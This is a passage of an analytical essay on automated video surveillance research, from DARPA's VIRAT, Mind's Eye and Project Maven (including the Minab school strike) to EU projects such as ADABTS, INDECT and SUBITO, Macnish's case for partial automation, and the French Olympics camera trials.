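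VIRAT moved beyond the laboratory slowly. The software company Kitware (2008) won a first-phase contract worth $6.7 million, and DARPA's *Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool (VIRAT) Phase III Sole Source* (2011) shows the programme entering its third phase three years later. In July 2013, Kitware (2013) announced funding from the Air Force Research Laboratory to build VIRAT's functions into an experimental environment for Air Force video analysts.

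### Verbs, and 130 targets at once

Mind's Eye, a five-year programme that DARPA launched in September 2010, set out to recognise a wider range of actions. James Donlon, its manager, told Airforce Technology that machine vision had so far mostly dealt with the "nouns" of a scene, meaning the objects in it. Mind's Eye was about the verbs, and Donlon chose 48 to start with. The software had four tasks:

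- judge whether a verb applied to a video
- describe the video in a sentence or more
- fill in gaps, such as what probably happened before or would happen next
- learn what was normal in longer videos and report anything that wasn't

Donlon wanted to put this software on the camera so that soldiers would get alerts instead of a video stream and scouts could stay out of danger. Soldiers could also give the cameras tasks. But in the last of the software's four tasks, the machine makes some of the choices that VIRAT left to the analyst. Nobody has to specify a U-turn or any other event in advance, because the software determines what is unusual from the video it has already processed.

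By 2011, preliminary results showed software recognising actions and describing them in text. Donlon had collected more than 8,000 videos for the programme, totalling 46 hours and averaging about 20 seconds each. Such clips are useful for teaching software verbs but, like the staged i-LIDS video, are a poor guide to false alarms in real use. Airforce Technology wrote that mature systems for military use might be many years away.

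Other projects expanded the area under surveillance. Bellanova and colleagues describe DARPA's Wide Area Video Surveillance, which used an array of visible-light and infrared cameras with about a billion pixels in total. It could select 130 independent targets and track them automatically. If one person can follow at most ten screens, as the control-room observations suggest, watching all the targets even superficially would take 13 people. Without them, only the machine would be following most targets. The project was for battlefields, but Bellanova and colleagues note that such systems could also do other surveillance.

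IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, took up similar problems. Its *Aladdin Video* describes a programme to search the clips that anyone with a digital camera can make, which are harder to analyse than broadcasts or planned surveillance. DIVA (Deep Intermodal Video Analytics), which began in 2017, returned to security footage and tried to detect activities across many cameras. NIST tested the software, partly on ground-camera footage collected for VIRAT, and measured how many activities it missed at a given rate of false alarms.

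### Project Maven

Project Maven had a more practical aim than these research programmes. A Pentagon memo set it up in April 2017 to get software into use quickly, at first for analysing drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. The software marked and labelled objects such as vehicles, so analysts had to do less of the searching themselves. An analyst could ignore a wrong label and would often have the video to check it against.

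Maven later became a targeting system. The Maven Smart System, which uses Palantir software, combines detections and intelligence from many sources, and officers use it to find and select targets as well as to look at video. Labelling mistakes can therefore do more harm than taking up a few seconds of a video analyst's time. If a building on a target list is mislabelled and nobody corrects it before the strike, people can be killed.

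The system was in use when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, since many officers can work in parallel and armed forces prepare target lists before a war starts.

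The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Iranian officials say it killed more than 175 children and teachers (Stewart and Zengerle 2026, Reuters). The research group Airwars puts the number of dead between 157 and 168, and has identified 123 of them as children (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

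Two US officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026) that a US military investigation had reached the preliminary finding that American forces carried out the strike on an Iranian elementary school. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* reports that officers at US Central Command had generated the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still listed the school building as part of the military base next to it.

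People disagree about what part AI played in this. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably an ordinary human mistake of a kind common in war. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) holds the military responsible, arguing that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

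Some of these accounts are compatible. Software can work as designed and still pass on a record that is years out of date, so Palantir could be right about its product while officers relied on it too much. Officers could also have made the same mistake with the same record without AI.

Either way, putting a person at the end of the process would not have been enough. An officer who checked the target against the same database would have seen it listed as a military building. To catch the error, the officer would have needed something the database didn't contain, such as a recent satellite image, and enough time to look at it.

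The Pentagon's investigation has to establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target and what the officers who approved the strike looked at. In May, a US commander said the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, and that it was nearing its end. More than four months after the strike, lawmakers quoted by Egypt Independent (2026) complained that the investigators had reportedly submitted their report in April but Congress still hadn't received it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek.

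## What the EU's research programmes set out to automate

The EU funded automated video surveillance before it had a security research programme. ADVISOR ran from 2000 to 2003 under an information technology programme, with Thales, Bull and two British universities among its partners. According to its *Final Report* (2003), ADVISOR was the first project to connect advanced video processing to a searchable database.

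Security became a research subject of its own after the September 11 attacks. In 2003, the European Commission convened a "Group of Personalities" that included politicians, research institutes and eight large companies, among them the arms makers BAE Systems, EADS, Finmeccanica and Thales. The group asked for at least €1 billion a year. The EU started with about €45 million for 2004 to 2006, then set aside €1.4 billion for security in its Seventh Framework Programme (FP7), which ran from 2007 to 2013.

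In December 2009, an advisory body called the European Security Research and Innovation Forum (ESRIF) published a research plan for the next 20 years. Bellanova and colleagues report that the plan made surveillance a top priority. To counter terrorism and organised crime, ESRIF wanted networks of satellites, aircraft and ground sensors, with control centres that could recognise and track targets automatically. For borders, it wanted systems that could watch wide areas and big crowds with few false alarms. It also wanted software to assess suspicious behaviour, and automated analysis that could draw on existing intelligence databases. ESRIF acknowledged that the effects of such tools on individuals and their rights "remain poorly understood", and asked for research on those effects too.

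Bellanova and colleagues found that the projects they surveyed largely matched these priorities. But ESRIF's report can't have inspired all of them. SUBITO's grant agreement dates from December 2008, and INDECT and ADABTS both started in 2009, months before the report came out. The report more likely recorded what officials, companies and security agencies had already agreed they wanted.

### What the projects were for

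SAPIENT's survey covered 38 FP7 projects and 20 American projects funded by DARPA or the National Science Foundation. The researchers noted up to three main aims for each project and grouped similar aims.

| Aim | EU projects (of 38) | US projects (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Identify people automatically | 5 | 2 |
| Recognise human activity | 7 | 2 |
| Track people | 5 | 5 |
| Detect intruders or illegal border crossings | 8 | 1 |
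| Predict terrorist acts, crimes and similar events | 2 | 2 |
| Study ethics | 7 | 0 |

The EU projects more often aimed at guarding borders and buildings, and the American ones at tracking. The project counts are a poor guide to spending because DARPA's projects usually had much larger budgets. The lists also cover different periods, with the EU list running from 2008 to 2014 and the American one starting with the 2010 budget.

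SAPIENT was itself one of the seven ethics projects. DARPA had no ethics projects on the list, although it had set up an internal privacy review panel. DARPA was also developing software to find threats in social networks, which none of the EU projects was doing.

Fourteen of the 58 projects used video, mostly from ordinary cameras, so usually the software was the new part. Bellanova and colleagues thought every advanced project aimed mainly to free surveillance from the limits and fatigue of human operators. These projects left people the "second step" of fine-tuning events the software had already filtered.

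As with VIRAT, somebody first had to decide what the software should look for, and four FP7 projects gave this job to different people.

### ADABTS and the meaning of "abnormal"

ADABTS began in August 2009, lasted four years and cost €3.5 million, according to SINTEF's *EU FP7*. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, was one of the partners, along with BAE Systems, the UK Home Office and a psychology institute of the Bulgarian interior ministry. According to ADABTS's *Final report*, the main objective was to use cameras and microphones to detect potentially threatening behaviour by people in crowds.

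The researchers first had to work out what such behaviour looks like. They analysed about 140 hours of footage of past incidents. They also tracked the eye movements of camera operators from town centres, airports and football stadiums to find out what the operators considered suspicious. Finally, they asked 28 experts to rate a list of signs by how important, frequent and useful to detect each was. The signs ranged from large whole-body movements to sweating and mumbling.

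The project considered three of clinical psychology's five criteria for abnormal behaviour relevant: the behaviour is statistically rare, it violates norms, or it is unexpected. None of these criteria measures danger, and someone dancing alone in a departure hall meets all three without threatening anyone.

Software modelled on what operators find suspicious could also reproduce any bias they have. The operators Norris and Armstrong observed in the 1990s often watched young people and black people for no obvious reason. The project's ethics board warned against hidden bias and wanted the system to detect unwanted behaviour instead of appearances, without using face or speech recognition. But appearance was one of the five categories of signs that the experts rated.

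The operators based their decisions on combinations of signs. According to CORDIS, an operator who noticed nervous behaviour would not raise an alarm without other suspicious signs. This is hard for software to replicate in a crowd, because it has to detect several signs and attribute them all to the same person.

The software followed people across overlapping cameras, learned their typical routes and reported unusual ones. A fight detector checked for rapid limb movements, such as punches and kicks. An audio system detected screams, gunshots and breaking glass through microphones, and located the source so that a camera could turn towards it. For test data, the researchers filmed professional and amateur actors in the entrance hall of a football stadium in The Hague. Up to 30 people at a time acted out scenes labelled "normal", "terrorist", "pick-pocket" and "aggression".

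The ADABTS system would point out a person or place, and the operator would decide what was going on there.

The results fell well short of the original aim. According to Vermeulen and Bellanova in *European ‘smart’ surveillance*, the project was meant to predict how behaviour would develop so that guards could intervene early. The finished software could tell calm scenes from rowdy ones, but it had trouble with subtler cases and detected only overt aggression. It tracked groups of up to a dozen well, though it sometimes confused people who came close together.

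In an online questionnaire, security professionals who saw demonstration material rated people-tracking high for usefulness and aggression detection fairly low. Many expected a lot of false alarms, partly because threatening and normal behaviour can look very similar. Their answers were not based on experience with the systems in a control room.

### INDECT and the dark screen

INDECT was much larger, running from January 2009 to June 2014 on a budget of €14.8 million, of which the EU paid €10.9 million. A university in Kraków led it, and the partners included the Polish police headquarters and the Police Service of Northern Ireland. Besides video surveillance, it developed tools for searching the web and for finding child abuse images on seized hard drives.

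For cameras, INDECT proposed "black/dark screen monitoring", in which the operator gets video only when the software detects a threat, and then decides whether and how to respond. This role almost exactly matches that of Macnish's blinkered operator. According to CORDIS, the developers presented it partly as a privacy measure, since a dishonest operator who can watch everybody all day may abuse that access.

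That is an advantage over the control rooms of the 1990s, where operators could follow anyone they liked, but it also means nobody can catch what the software misses.

Vermeulen and Bellanova, who both worked on SAPIENT, write that INDECT loosely defined abnormal behaviour as "potentially dangerous to society" or related to crime, and that police departments set the parameters. The targets included knives, guns and unattended luggage, as well as sounds such as explosions and cries for help in European languages. Vermeulen and Bellanova were more worried about the search for dangerous situations and behaviour than about the search for dangerous objects.

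INDECT's objectives, as published on CORDIS, include "recognition of abnormal behaviour or violence", while its final summary uses "criminal behavior" in place of "abnormal behaviour". Between the two, the press criticised the project, and members of the European Parliament asked more than 20 written questions about it in two years. INDECT responded that it had not introduced the term "abnormal" and understood it to mean criminal behaviour.

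The new word is clearer for the public but doesn't make the software's task easier. One of INDECT's examples of criminal behaviour was leaving luggage with a bomb in it at an airport. A camera can show that someone has left a bag, but whether this is a crime depends on what is inside.

INDECT's main results were more than 50 working prototypes, over 400 scientific papers and several medals from trade fairs. The original plan included a pilot installation at various points in cities, but a team from Gdańsk instead set up its camera and microphone stations at a science park and on a university campus. The team tested them with staged events in which everyone present knew about the test. Like the staged i-LIDS video, such tests are a poor guide to how often the system would alert an operator on an ordinary Saturday night.

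### SUBITO and the abandoned bag

SUBITO had a narrower target than either of these projects. It set out to find abandoned bags, identify who had left them and establish where that person had gone. Its engineers defined "abandoned" after visiting security staff and had to revise the definition twice, according to SUBITO's *Final Report*.

The first version of the rule for detecting abandoned bags came from an earlier EU project. A bag counted as unattended if nobody was within two metres of it, and as abandoned if this lasted 30 seconds. In the tests this rule never raised the correct alarm, because somebody was always standing close enough to the bag.

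The second version added an owner, the person nearest to the bag when it first appeared. The bag counted as unattended if the owner was more than two metres away, even if other people were nearby. This worked better, but it would raise a false alarm if a traveller had asked a friend to watch the bag.

In the third version, the software counted a bag as unattended only if nobody from the owner's group was within two metres. It inferred groups from the way people walked, using the model by Sochman and Hogg that Macnish describes. This version performed best. Its remaining errors occurred when the software had too little evidence that two people were together before one of them walked off.

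SUBITO also developed a method to predict where people were heading, since a bag's owner who is going to buy a coffee is less worrying than one walking to the exit. Face recognition was meant to help find the owner again on other cameras, but it worked only if the person's head was turned less than 25 degrees from the camera and the eyes were more than 20 pixels apart. The engineers therefore recommended placing the face recognition cameras at stairs, passages and entrances, where people have to file past.

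SUBITO gave the operator more freedom than INDECT's design did. The project called its system "advisory", and the operator could look at any camera, replay video and choose which face images to search with. Macnish's argument for partial automation developed from work on SUBITO.

An exact definition is also easier for outsiders to dispute. A traveller can object that 30 seconds is too short, but would struggle to challenge a report of "suspicious behaviour". SUBITO's ethical assessment made a similar point in the system's favour. It also warned that the system's models of groups and intentions came from European data and could produce more false alarms about people of other backgrounds. Operators who kept getting alerts about the same ethnic groups might then stop trusting the system and miss real threats.

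SUBITO considered a detection rate of almost 100% necessary for customers to adopt a system. In the final tests in October 2011, the success rate on 15 staged sequences ranged from 25% to 83%, with a median of 50%. The system did best with one person and one bag, and worst in three sequences with only two people and one or two bags.

Even these figures are generous, because the testers counted a result as a success if at least one module in the processing chain got its part right. Suppose one module finds the bag, a second identifies its owner and a third locates the owner, and each is right half the time, independently of the others. At least one is right in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of cases. A guard running after the owner needs all three to be right, which happens in only 0.5³ = 12.5% of cases.

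The testers also left out the operator's screen because they didn't consider it essential for evaluating performance, so the tests didn't measure whether the system made the operator's job easier. People at the final demonstration rated reducing the operator's workload "quite important" and gave the system three out of five for achieving it.

### SAMURAI and learning what is normal

SAMURAI's developers thought that existing systems produced too many false alarms because they relied on fixed rules. Their software was for sites such as airport terminals. It learned what was normal there from unlabelled video so, as in Mind's Eye, nobody had to define "abnormal" in advance. According to CORDIS, the software grouped movements into activities and activities into typical patterns for the whole scene, then reported events that didn't fit.

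This approach avoids the risk of a bad definition, but it uses rarity as a proxy for danger. The software could flag a harmless brass band in the terminal because it is unusual, and may learn to treat pickpockets who work the same escalator every day as normal. The developers acknowledged that such systems are hard to evaluate, since nobody knows in advance which events they will have to detect.

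SAMURAI therefore gave operators two ways to train the software. They could give it an example of a behaviour to find, and sometimes one was enough. The software could also send them cases it had classified with low confidence and use their answers to improve later alerts. This gave operators some influence over the first judgement as well as the second. They had less influence over events that the software classified as normal with high confidence, because it had no cause to send them those.

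SAMURAI's users wanted few false alarms and as little tuning as possible, so operators will tolerate only a limited number of questions. The project reported that its methods detected anomalies better than standard approaches in three crowded public scenes, and that its system had "much reduced" false alarms.

The SAMURAI researchers had planned to steer cameras automatically towards events of interest. Security rules at the test sites and concerns about collecting images of identifiable faces prevented this, so they worked on filtering the video instead.

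### The defence that it was only research

ADABTS and INDECT answered critics by saying that they were research projects and could not be responsible for how others applied their technology. INDECT added that any EU country using it would have to respect fundamental rights. ADABTS compared its work to visual ethnography or anthropology, since it used video only for research and had no immediate intention of preventing crime.

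Vermeulen and Bellanova objected that ADABTS's legal and ethical analysis covered only the restrictions on its own tests and research, not the legal implications of using the technology afterwards. They thought INDECT's approach was similar. Filming consenting actors in a stadium raises few legal problems, but ADABTS was preparing for uses like filming 20,000 football fans and analysing the pitch of their voices, which raise many more.

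The objection seems right about ADABTS. Its final summary discusses future systems mostly in brief remarks, such as one that regulations may need adjusting to automatic detection. BAE Systems and the Norwegian firm Detec already planned to advertise their participation in the project to increase sales.

SUBITO did more, commissioning a privacy impact assessment and considering how others might misuse parts of the system, such as using the threat analysis to pick out minority groups. But its first ethics expert left and a replacement joined only after a long gap, so the assessment influenced the engineering less than intended. This work also soon moved beyond research, when the University of Reading combined its bag detector with a BAE Systems threat management system for a Home Office aviation security programme.

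DETECTER, another of the FP7 ethics projects, invited developers from INDECT, ADABTS and SAMURAI to a meeting where they faced questions about discrimination and illegitimate uses. Marco Malacarne, the Commission's head of security research, introduced the meeting. According to CORDIS, he said it was inadequate to absolve technology researchers of responsibility for ethical issues.

### Horizon 2020 and after

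FP7's successor, Horizon 2020, funded research from 2014 to 2020. One of its projects, SURVANT, helped investigators search recorded video, much as DARPA's VIRAT did for drone footage. An investigator could search for a person in a red blouse at a certain place and time, or for anyone loitering next to a car. According to CORDIS's *AI system finds and predicts criminal patterns in vast troves of surveillance*, the software also automatically detected certain crimes, including graffiti-painting, fighting and pickpocketing, and could turn events into a narrative.

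Investigators who type a query choose what the system searches for, as VIRAT's analysts did. The automatic crime detection and the narrative shift more of the judgement to the system. An investigator who reads that a man followed a woman and took her purse may watch the video differently from one who has to work out what happened. SURVANT aimed to prove the system in an operational environment, but the article gives no error rates.

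iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019 with €4.5 million from the EU, was far more controversial. Before a trip, travellers would sit in front of a webcam and answer questions from an animated border guard. Software analysed small facial movements for signs of lying and contributed to a risk score, which a human guard would see when the traveller reached the border. The project ran pilots with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

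An early laboratory test of the lie detector involved only 32 people, and the software classified about three quarters of them correctly. If it were equally accurate at a real border where 100 of 10,000 travellers lie, it would flag 75 liars and 2,475 honest travellers, so about 3% of the people it flagged would be lying. The guard would have to clear the other 97%, with little evidence except a second interview with someone the software had just flagged as lying.

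Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments, and sued when the agency refused to release many of them. In 2021, the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had wrongly withheld some material but could keep other parts secret to protect the consortium's commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023. The case concerned access to documents, so neither court decided whether lie detection at borders is lawful.

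BODEGA, another Horizon 2020 project, studied border guards and how automated checks were changing their work. SAPIENT had only inferred such changes from research plans. Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027, continues to fund research on policing and border management under the heading "Civil Security for Society".

### Who set the agenda

Ben Hayes argued in *NeoConOpticon*, a 2009 report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, that the companies selling surveillance equipment had too much influence over what the EU paid to develop. In his account, large defence and technology companies helped design the security programme through bodies such as the Group of Personalities, then received much of its funding. Bellanova and colleagues also trace the programme partly to efforts to reorganise Europe's defence market and create a new market for internal security.

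The project records support part of this. SELEX Galileo, the defence electronics company that coordinated SUBITO, wrote afterwards that the project had helped it understand the civil security market. The company was also interested in linking ground cameras with airborne sensors over hundreds of square kilometres to raise alerts based on people's "pattern of life", a much broader task than detecting an abandoned suitcase.

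Groups outside industry also had influence. Universities did much of the research in all four FP7 projects, and police forces and other users helped set requirements. The EU also paid for seven projects to examine the ethics of surveillance. Some of the programme's most persistent critics, including Vermeulen and Bellanova, were funded by it.

The Commission usually defends the programmes by saying that independent experts evaluate the proposals and that sensitive projects undergo ethics reviews. Nine reviewers examined INDECT in Brussels in March 2011, for example. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that companies simply awarded themselves grants, but a weaker one to Hayes's complaint about who decides what the calls for proposals cover. An ethics panel can demand changes to a behaviour detector only after the EU has decided to seek one.

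## The case for automating only part of the work

SUBITO's engineers built software that raises alerts and left the decisions to an operator. In *Unblinking Eyes*, Macnish argues that this arrangement is better than having either a person or a computer do everything. The argument is mostly about whether surveillance works. Macnish borrows a principle from the ethics of war, that a war with no chance of success is unjustified. Surveillance takes some privacy from the people under it, so a system that can't achieve its purpose takes that privacy for no benefit.

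### Why neither a person nor a computer should do everything

An operator with 50 screens has to ignore most of them and, Macnish argues, tends to choose what to watch by stereotype. The main evidence for this is Norris and Armstrong's study, which Macnish considers a weak guide to current operators. It was small and predates most of the growth in the number of British cameras, and operators may have become more professional since.

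Macnish uses invented cities to show that stereotypes can be inefficient as well as unfair. Cleptopolis has 10,000 inhabitants, including 2,000 teenagers. Every teenager shoplifts, but so do 3,000 other people. Operators who watched only teenagers would suspect nobody wrongly, but they would miss 60% of the shoplifters. In Diebesstadt, only teenagers shoplift, but 900 of the 2,000 don't, so the same policy would wrongly put them under suspicion. Real cities have both problems. The policy can also seem justified by its results, because the more closely operators watch teenagers, the more teenage shoplifters they catch.

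The philosopher Emrys Westacott pointed out that a machine that clocks speeds and issues tickets is unaffected by a driver's race, class or manner. Macnish replies that this isn't true of every machine. Software that looks for shoplifters needs a description of how shoplifters behave, and somebody has to write it or derive it from data. If the data are recordings by operators who mostly filmed teenagers, the software will look for the way teenagers shoplift. In Cleptopolis it would catch 2,000 people and seem successful, and nobody would learn about the other 3,000. A bias in the code also affects everyone the system watches, rather than only the people on one prejudiced operator's screens.

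Macnish sees some advantages in biased code over a biased operator. An unintended bias is arguably less insulting, and one update can correct it everywhere overnight. But someone has to notice the bias first, which is one reason to keep a person in the process.

### Who belongs with whom

Macnish's main example of biased code is SUBITO's software for working out which people in a crowd are together. In *Who knows who*, Sochman and Hogg (2011) reversed a standard crowd simulation, which uses a list of who is with whom to calculate how everyone will walk. Their software takes the paths people actually took and works out which groups would best explain them.

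To judge whether people are together, the software needs assumptions about how much distance they keep, and Macnish worries that these may fit only some cultures. If a couple come from a place where companions walk further apart than the software's assumptions allow, it treats them as strangers. When one of them leaves a suitcase with the other and goes to buy a ticket, it reports an abandoned bag, though a Western couple could do the same without causing an alert.

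The research on walking supports part of this. *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures* (Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty, 2009), which Macnish cites, found that Indians and Germans walked at practically the same speed when they had room (1.27 and 1.24 metres a second). As crowds grew denser, the Germans slowed down more sharply. *Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) added French walkers and compared the minimum space people kept from the person in front, which was about 45 centimetres in France, 37 in Germany and 22 in India.

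These differences could also cause the opposite error to the one Macnish describes. If the model is based on the distances German strangers keep, it may classify two Indian strangers who stand closer together as companions. One of them could then abandon a bag beside the other without triggering an alert. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that the software's accuracy may vary between cultures than the claim that non-Westerners will get more false alerts. In staged outdoor trials that Adams and Ferryman describe in *The Future of Video Analytics for Surveillance and Its Ethical Implications*, the detector's only error also came from wrongly grouping two people.

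Macnish uses the example to criticise full automation and notes that Sochman and Hogg designed their software for a system with an operator. An operator who gets a false alert about the couple can see on the screen that somebody is looking after the suitcase.

### Which operator should have the free view

Macnish argues for combining computers and human operators because they have different strengths. A computer can watch every camera without tiring, but it recognises only what its code covers. A person tires quickly but is much better at working out what somebody intends. Because the computer reduces or prioritises the material, the operator also has less need to rely on stereotypes to filter it.

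This doesn't guarantee a fair result. An operator may notice that the software keeps flagging the same group and report it, or may share the bias and notice nothing. An operator may also overrule a correct alert. Macnish imagines one who dismisses an alert about a middle-aged shoplifter because "only teenagers do that sort of thing". A blinkered operator has less scope for prejudice than an unblinkered one because they can't look for their own targets.

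Even so, Macnish preferred that operators using the software of 2012 could see every screen, because it could detect so few kinds of behaviour that they would often notice something it had missed. As software improves, an operator watching every screen increasingly duplicates its work and would do better to concentrate on the alerts.

A made-up example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose there are 100 real events, and an unblinkered operator acts on 90% of the correct alerts and spots 20% of the events the software misses.

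| | Software finds | Operator acts on | Operator also spots | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak software | 40 | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Strong software | 90 | 81 | 2 | 83 |

In general, the share of events caught is *hk* + (1 − *h*)*u*, where *h* is the share the software finds, *k* the share of correct alerts the operator acts on, and *u* the share of missed events the operator spots. For a blinkered operator, *u* is zero. Without the free view, the operator catches 12 fewer events with the weak software but only two fewer with the strong software. The real loss with the strong software may be even smaller, because the events it misses are likely to be hard for a person to spot too.

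### Keeping false alerts on purpose

An operator who trusts the software too much may approve every alert without checking it properly. Macnish suggests that some false alerts could help prevent this, because operators who know that 60% of their alerts will be false may be less tempted to rely on the software. Macnish gives no experimental evidence for the figure, and limits the suggestion to cases where a false alert would do very little harm to the person flagged.

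Reducing the number of missed targets can also mean accepting more false alerts. Macnish imagines a discovery that healthy terrorists about to destroy a plane almost always walk at 60 metres a minute. Software that looked only for that speed would miss a terrorist with a limp, so it may be worth flagging everyone who walks at that speed or slower. But the extra people under suspicion would include many who are old or have trouble walking, so the burden would not be shared evenly.

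Loosening the filter is harder to justify if the only aim is to keep operators alert. Suppose good software produces 40 correct alerts and 10 false ones, and a complacent operator approves half of the false ones. Staff then approach five innocent people. To make 60% of the alerts false, the organisation would have to add 50 false alerts, bringing the total number of false ones to 60. The operator would then have to reject 55 of the 60, or 92%, just to keep the number of innocent people approached at five. Operators would also study another 50 innocent people on screen. Unless the looser filter also finds more real targets, the policy is worthwhile only if it makes operators far more careful.

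Results from France suggest that operators will put up with a lot of error. A 2023 law allowed software to analyse live video at large events, initially as an experiment for the Paris Olympics, with operators judging the alerts. The official assessment, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), reports that the national railway SNCF got 270 alerts about abandoned objects during the Games. Of these, 168 (62%) were false, which is almost exactly Macnish's figure. Another 81 correctly reported objects that turned out to be cleaning equipment, so only 21 alerts were useful. SNCF nevertheless said that its operators accepted the errors well.

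Cannes had a worse experience with software from a different company. During its film festival, operators handled 25,639 of 37,194 alarms, and not one of those required an officer to go and look. In the early tests, some staff in Cannes and at the Paris police became discouraged because they got too many alerts, most of them irrelevant. Cannes later raised its alert threshold. So the number of false alerts seems to matter as well as their share, and neither case shows that false alerts made anyone more attentive.

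Most of SNCF's false alerts did not harm the public, since they were about things like benches and puddles. But the committee also found that the software sometimes classified people, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects when they were sitting or standing still. Someone who spends all day in a station could repeatedly attract an operator's attention for keeping still.

An organisation could test whether its operators check alerts without flagging any member of the public. Airports test screeners by inserting fake weapons into images. A camera system could do the reverse, presenting recordings of actors in harmless scenes as alerts. Operators who approved these alerts would find out that they had stopped checking.

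### Privacy and distance

Macnish's argument so far concerns which system works best. The rest of *Unblinking Eyes* considers two other effects on the people watched.

One consideration is privacy. A woman called Jessica walks into a shop that sells lingerie and sex toys, and the camera operator, John, is her ex-boyfriend. If John were standing in the street, she would probably see him and come back another day, but she cannot know that he is behind the camera. (Norris suggested to Macnish that towns could put up photographs of their camera operators.) Software has no personal interest in Jessica, and if John were blinkered, meaning that he saw only what the software flagged, he would see her only if she did something that triggered it. An unblinkered John could still follow her, and might feel freer to do so if he expected the software to deal with real threats. Macnish therefore clearly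 favours the blinkered operator on privacy grounds.

Macnish thinks the other effect, distance, can help or hinder operators. An operator in a control room isn't in danger and has time to think or ask for advice, so may judge a violent scene more calmly than an officer in the middle of it. But the operator usually can't hear what people are saying, and may hesitate when someone on the spot would have stepped in. An operator who believes that Asian people commit more crime may also never meet anyone who challenges that belief.

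More automation increases the distance between operators and the people they watch, and leaves less room for discretion. This prevents some prejudiced decisions, but also some kind ones. Macnish gives the example of a homeless person on London's Underground who has no travel card and no easy way of getting one. A member of staff might listen to this person, but a ticket barrier can't. In a blinkered system, a person who needs help may have to behave suspiciously to get the operator's attention.

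Macnish concludes that if the good and bad effects of distance cancel out, and the software is good enough, the blinkered operator is preferable on grounds of privacy. It is a large assumption that the effects cancel out, because the people spared a prejudiced decision may not be the people who lose a sympathetic one.

The conclusion also depends on where the system is used. Macnish favours blinkered operators where the people watched are diverse, because an operator's stereotypes do more damage there. But software like Sochman and Hogg's is also most likely to misjudge people in diverse crowds. A blinkered operator in an international airport could correct the resulting false alerts but would never see the bags the software had wrongly ignored.

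### Other defenders of shared work

Seven years earlier, Surette (2005), in *The thinking eye*, had made a similar case for "second-generation" cameras, which evaluate their own pictures. First-generation cameras are "dumb" because a person has to do this. Surette thought the new systems would ease the old control rooms' problems with too much video, boredom, voyeurism and profiling. The new worry was that surveillance would expand and become more intrusive, so Surette advised against adopting the technology automatically or just because it was available and affordable. How people decided whether to install it would largely determine if it helped the police control crime much better.

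That worry fits what happened in France. A Sénat review found the Olympic results too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it, but gave reasons for extending the trial, including unanimous praise from the organisations that had used the software. A new law has extended the experiment to 2030, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a group that campaigns against the technology. The group says the law also allows the technology to be used around buildings that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, for up to three months at a time, with no limit on renewals while the threat lasts. Partial automation makes it practical to watch more places, so total intrusion can increase even if each camera intrudes less.

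More recent defenders argue that people and machines can complement each other. *Cognitive challenges of security surveillance* argues that intelligent tools can support operators without entirely replacing them, and that designers need to allow for the limits of human attention. An article in The Conversation reports that groups of at least five people plus an algorithm found faces in crowd scenes more accurately than people or the algorithm alone. However, everyone in that experiment judged every picture, so unlike an operator who sees only what the algorithm flags, they had a chance to correct its misses.

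### When two stages are better than one

The software has to find more than the operator would have found without it, which can be easy. If events are spread evenly over 100 screens and an operator can follow ten, the operator will see at most 10% of them. With the weak software in the table, even a blinkered operator acts on 36 events out of 100. But the software must also not produce more alerts than people can handle, and some detectors in the French trials fell far short. At the Cannes festival, the firearm detector raised alerts about outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, while missing some of the guns that police officers were carrying. Raising the threshold does not always help. Paris's transport operator, RATP, set its crowd-movement detector to react only to very fast movements and got no alerts at all during the Olympics, according to the Comité d'évaluation.

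The operator also has to be paying attention when an alert arrives. The Paris police had to assign an officer to a separate workstation to watch for alerts, which was difficult at busy times. The alerts made no sound, so the officer had to keep looking at the screen, which meant the same tedious waiting that automation was meant to remove.

Even an attentive operator adds little if people and software make the same mistakes. Suppose a checker who sees random pairs of strangers' faces wrongly accepts 2% of them as the same person. If the checker's errors were unrelated to the software's, the checker would accept only two of 100 false face-recognition alerts. But the software picked those 100 pairs because the faces were alike, so the checker might accept 40. Biased software is likewise harder to correct if its operators share the bias. False alerts were easier to recognize when SNCF used software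 to detect abandoned objects. Station furniture caused 94 of the 168 false alerts, and reflections, puddles and lighting caused another 35. A person is unlikely to mistake any of these for a suitcase for long.

The way a system presents an alert can also affect whether the operator's errors differ from the software's. The software in the French trials showed operators what kind of event it had detected but did not mark it in the picture. RATP would have liked a marker, which could have made checking faster. SNCF didn't want one because it preferred its staff to analyse the picture without the software's influence.

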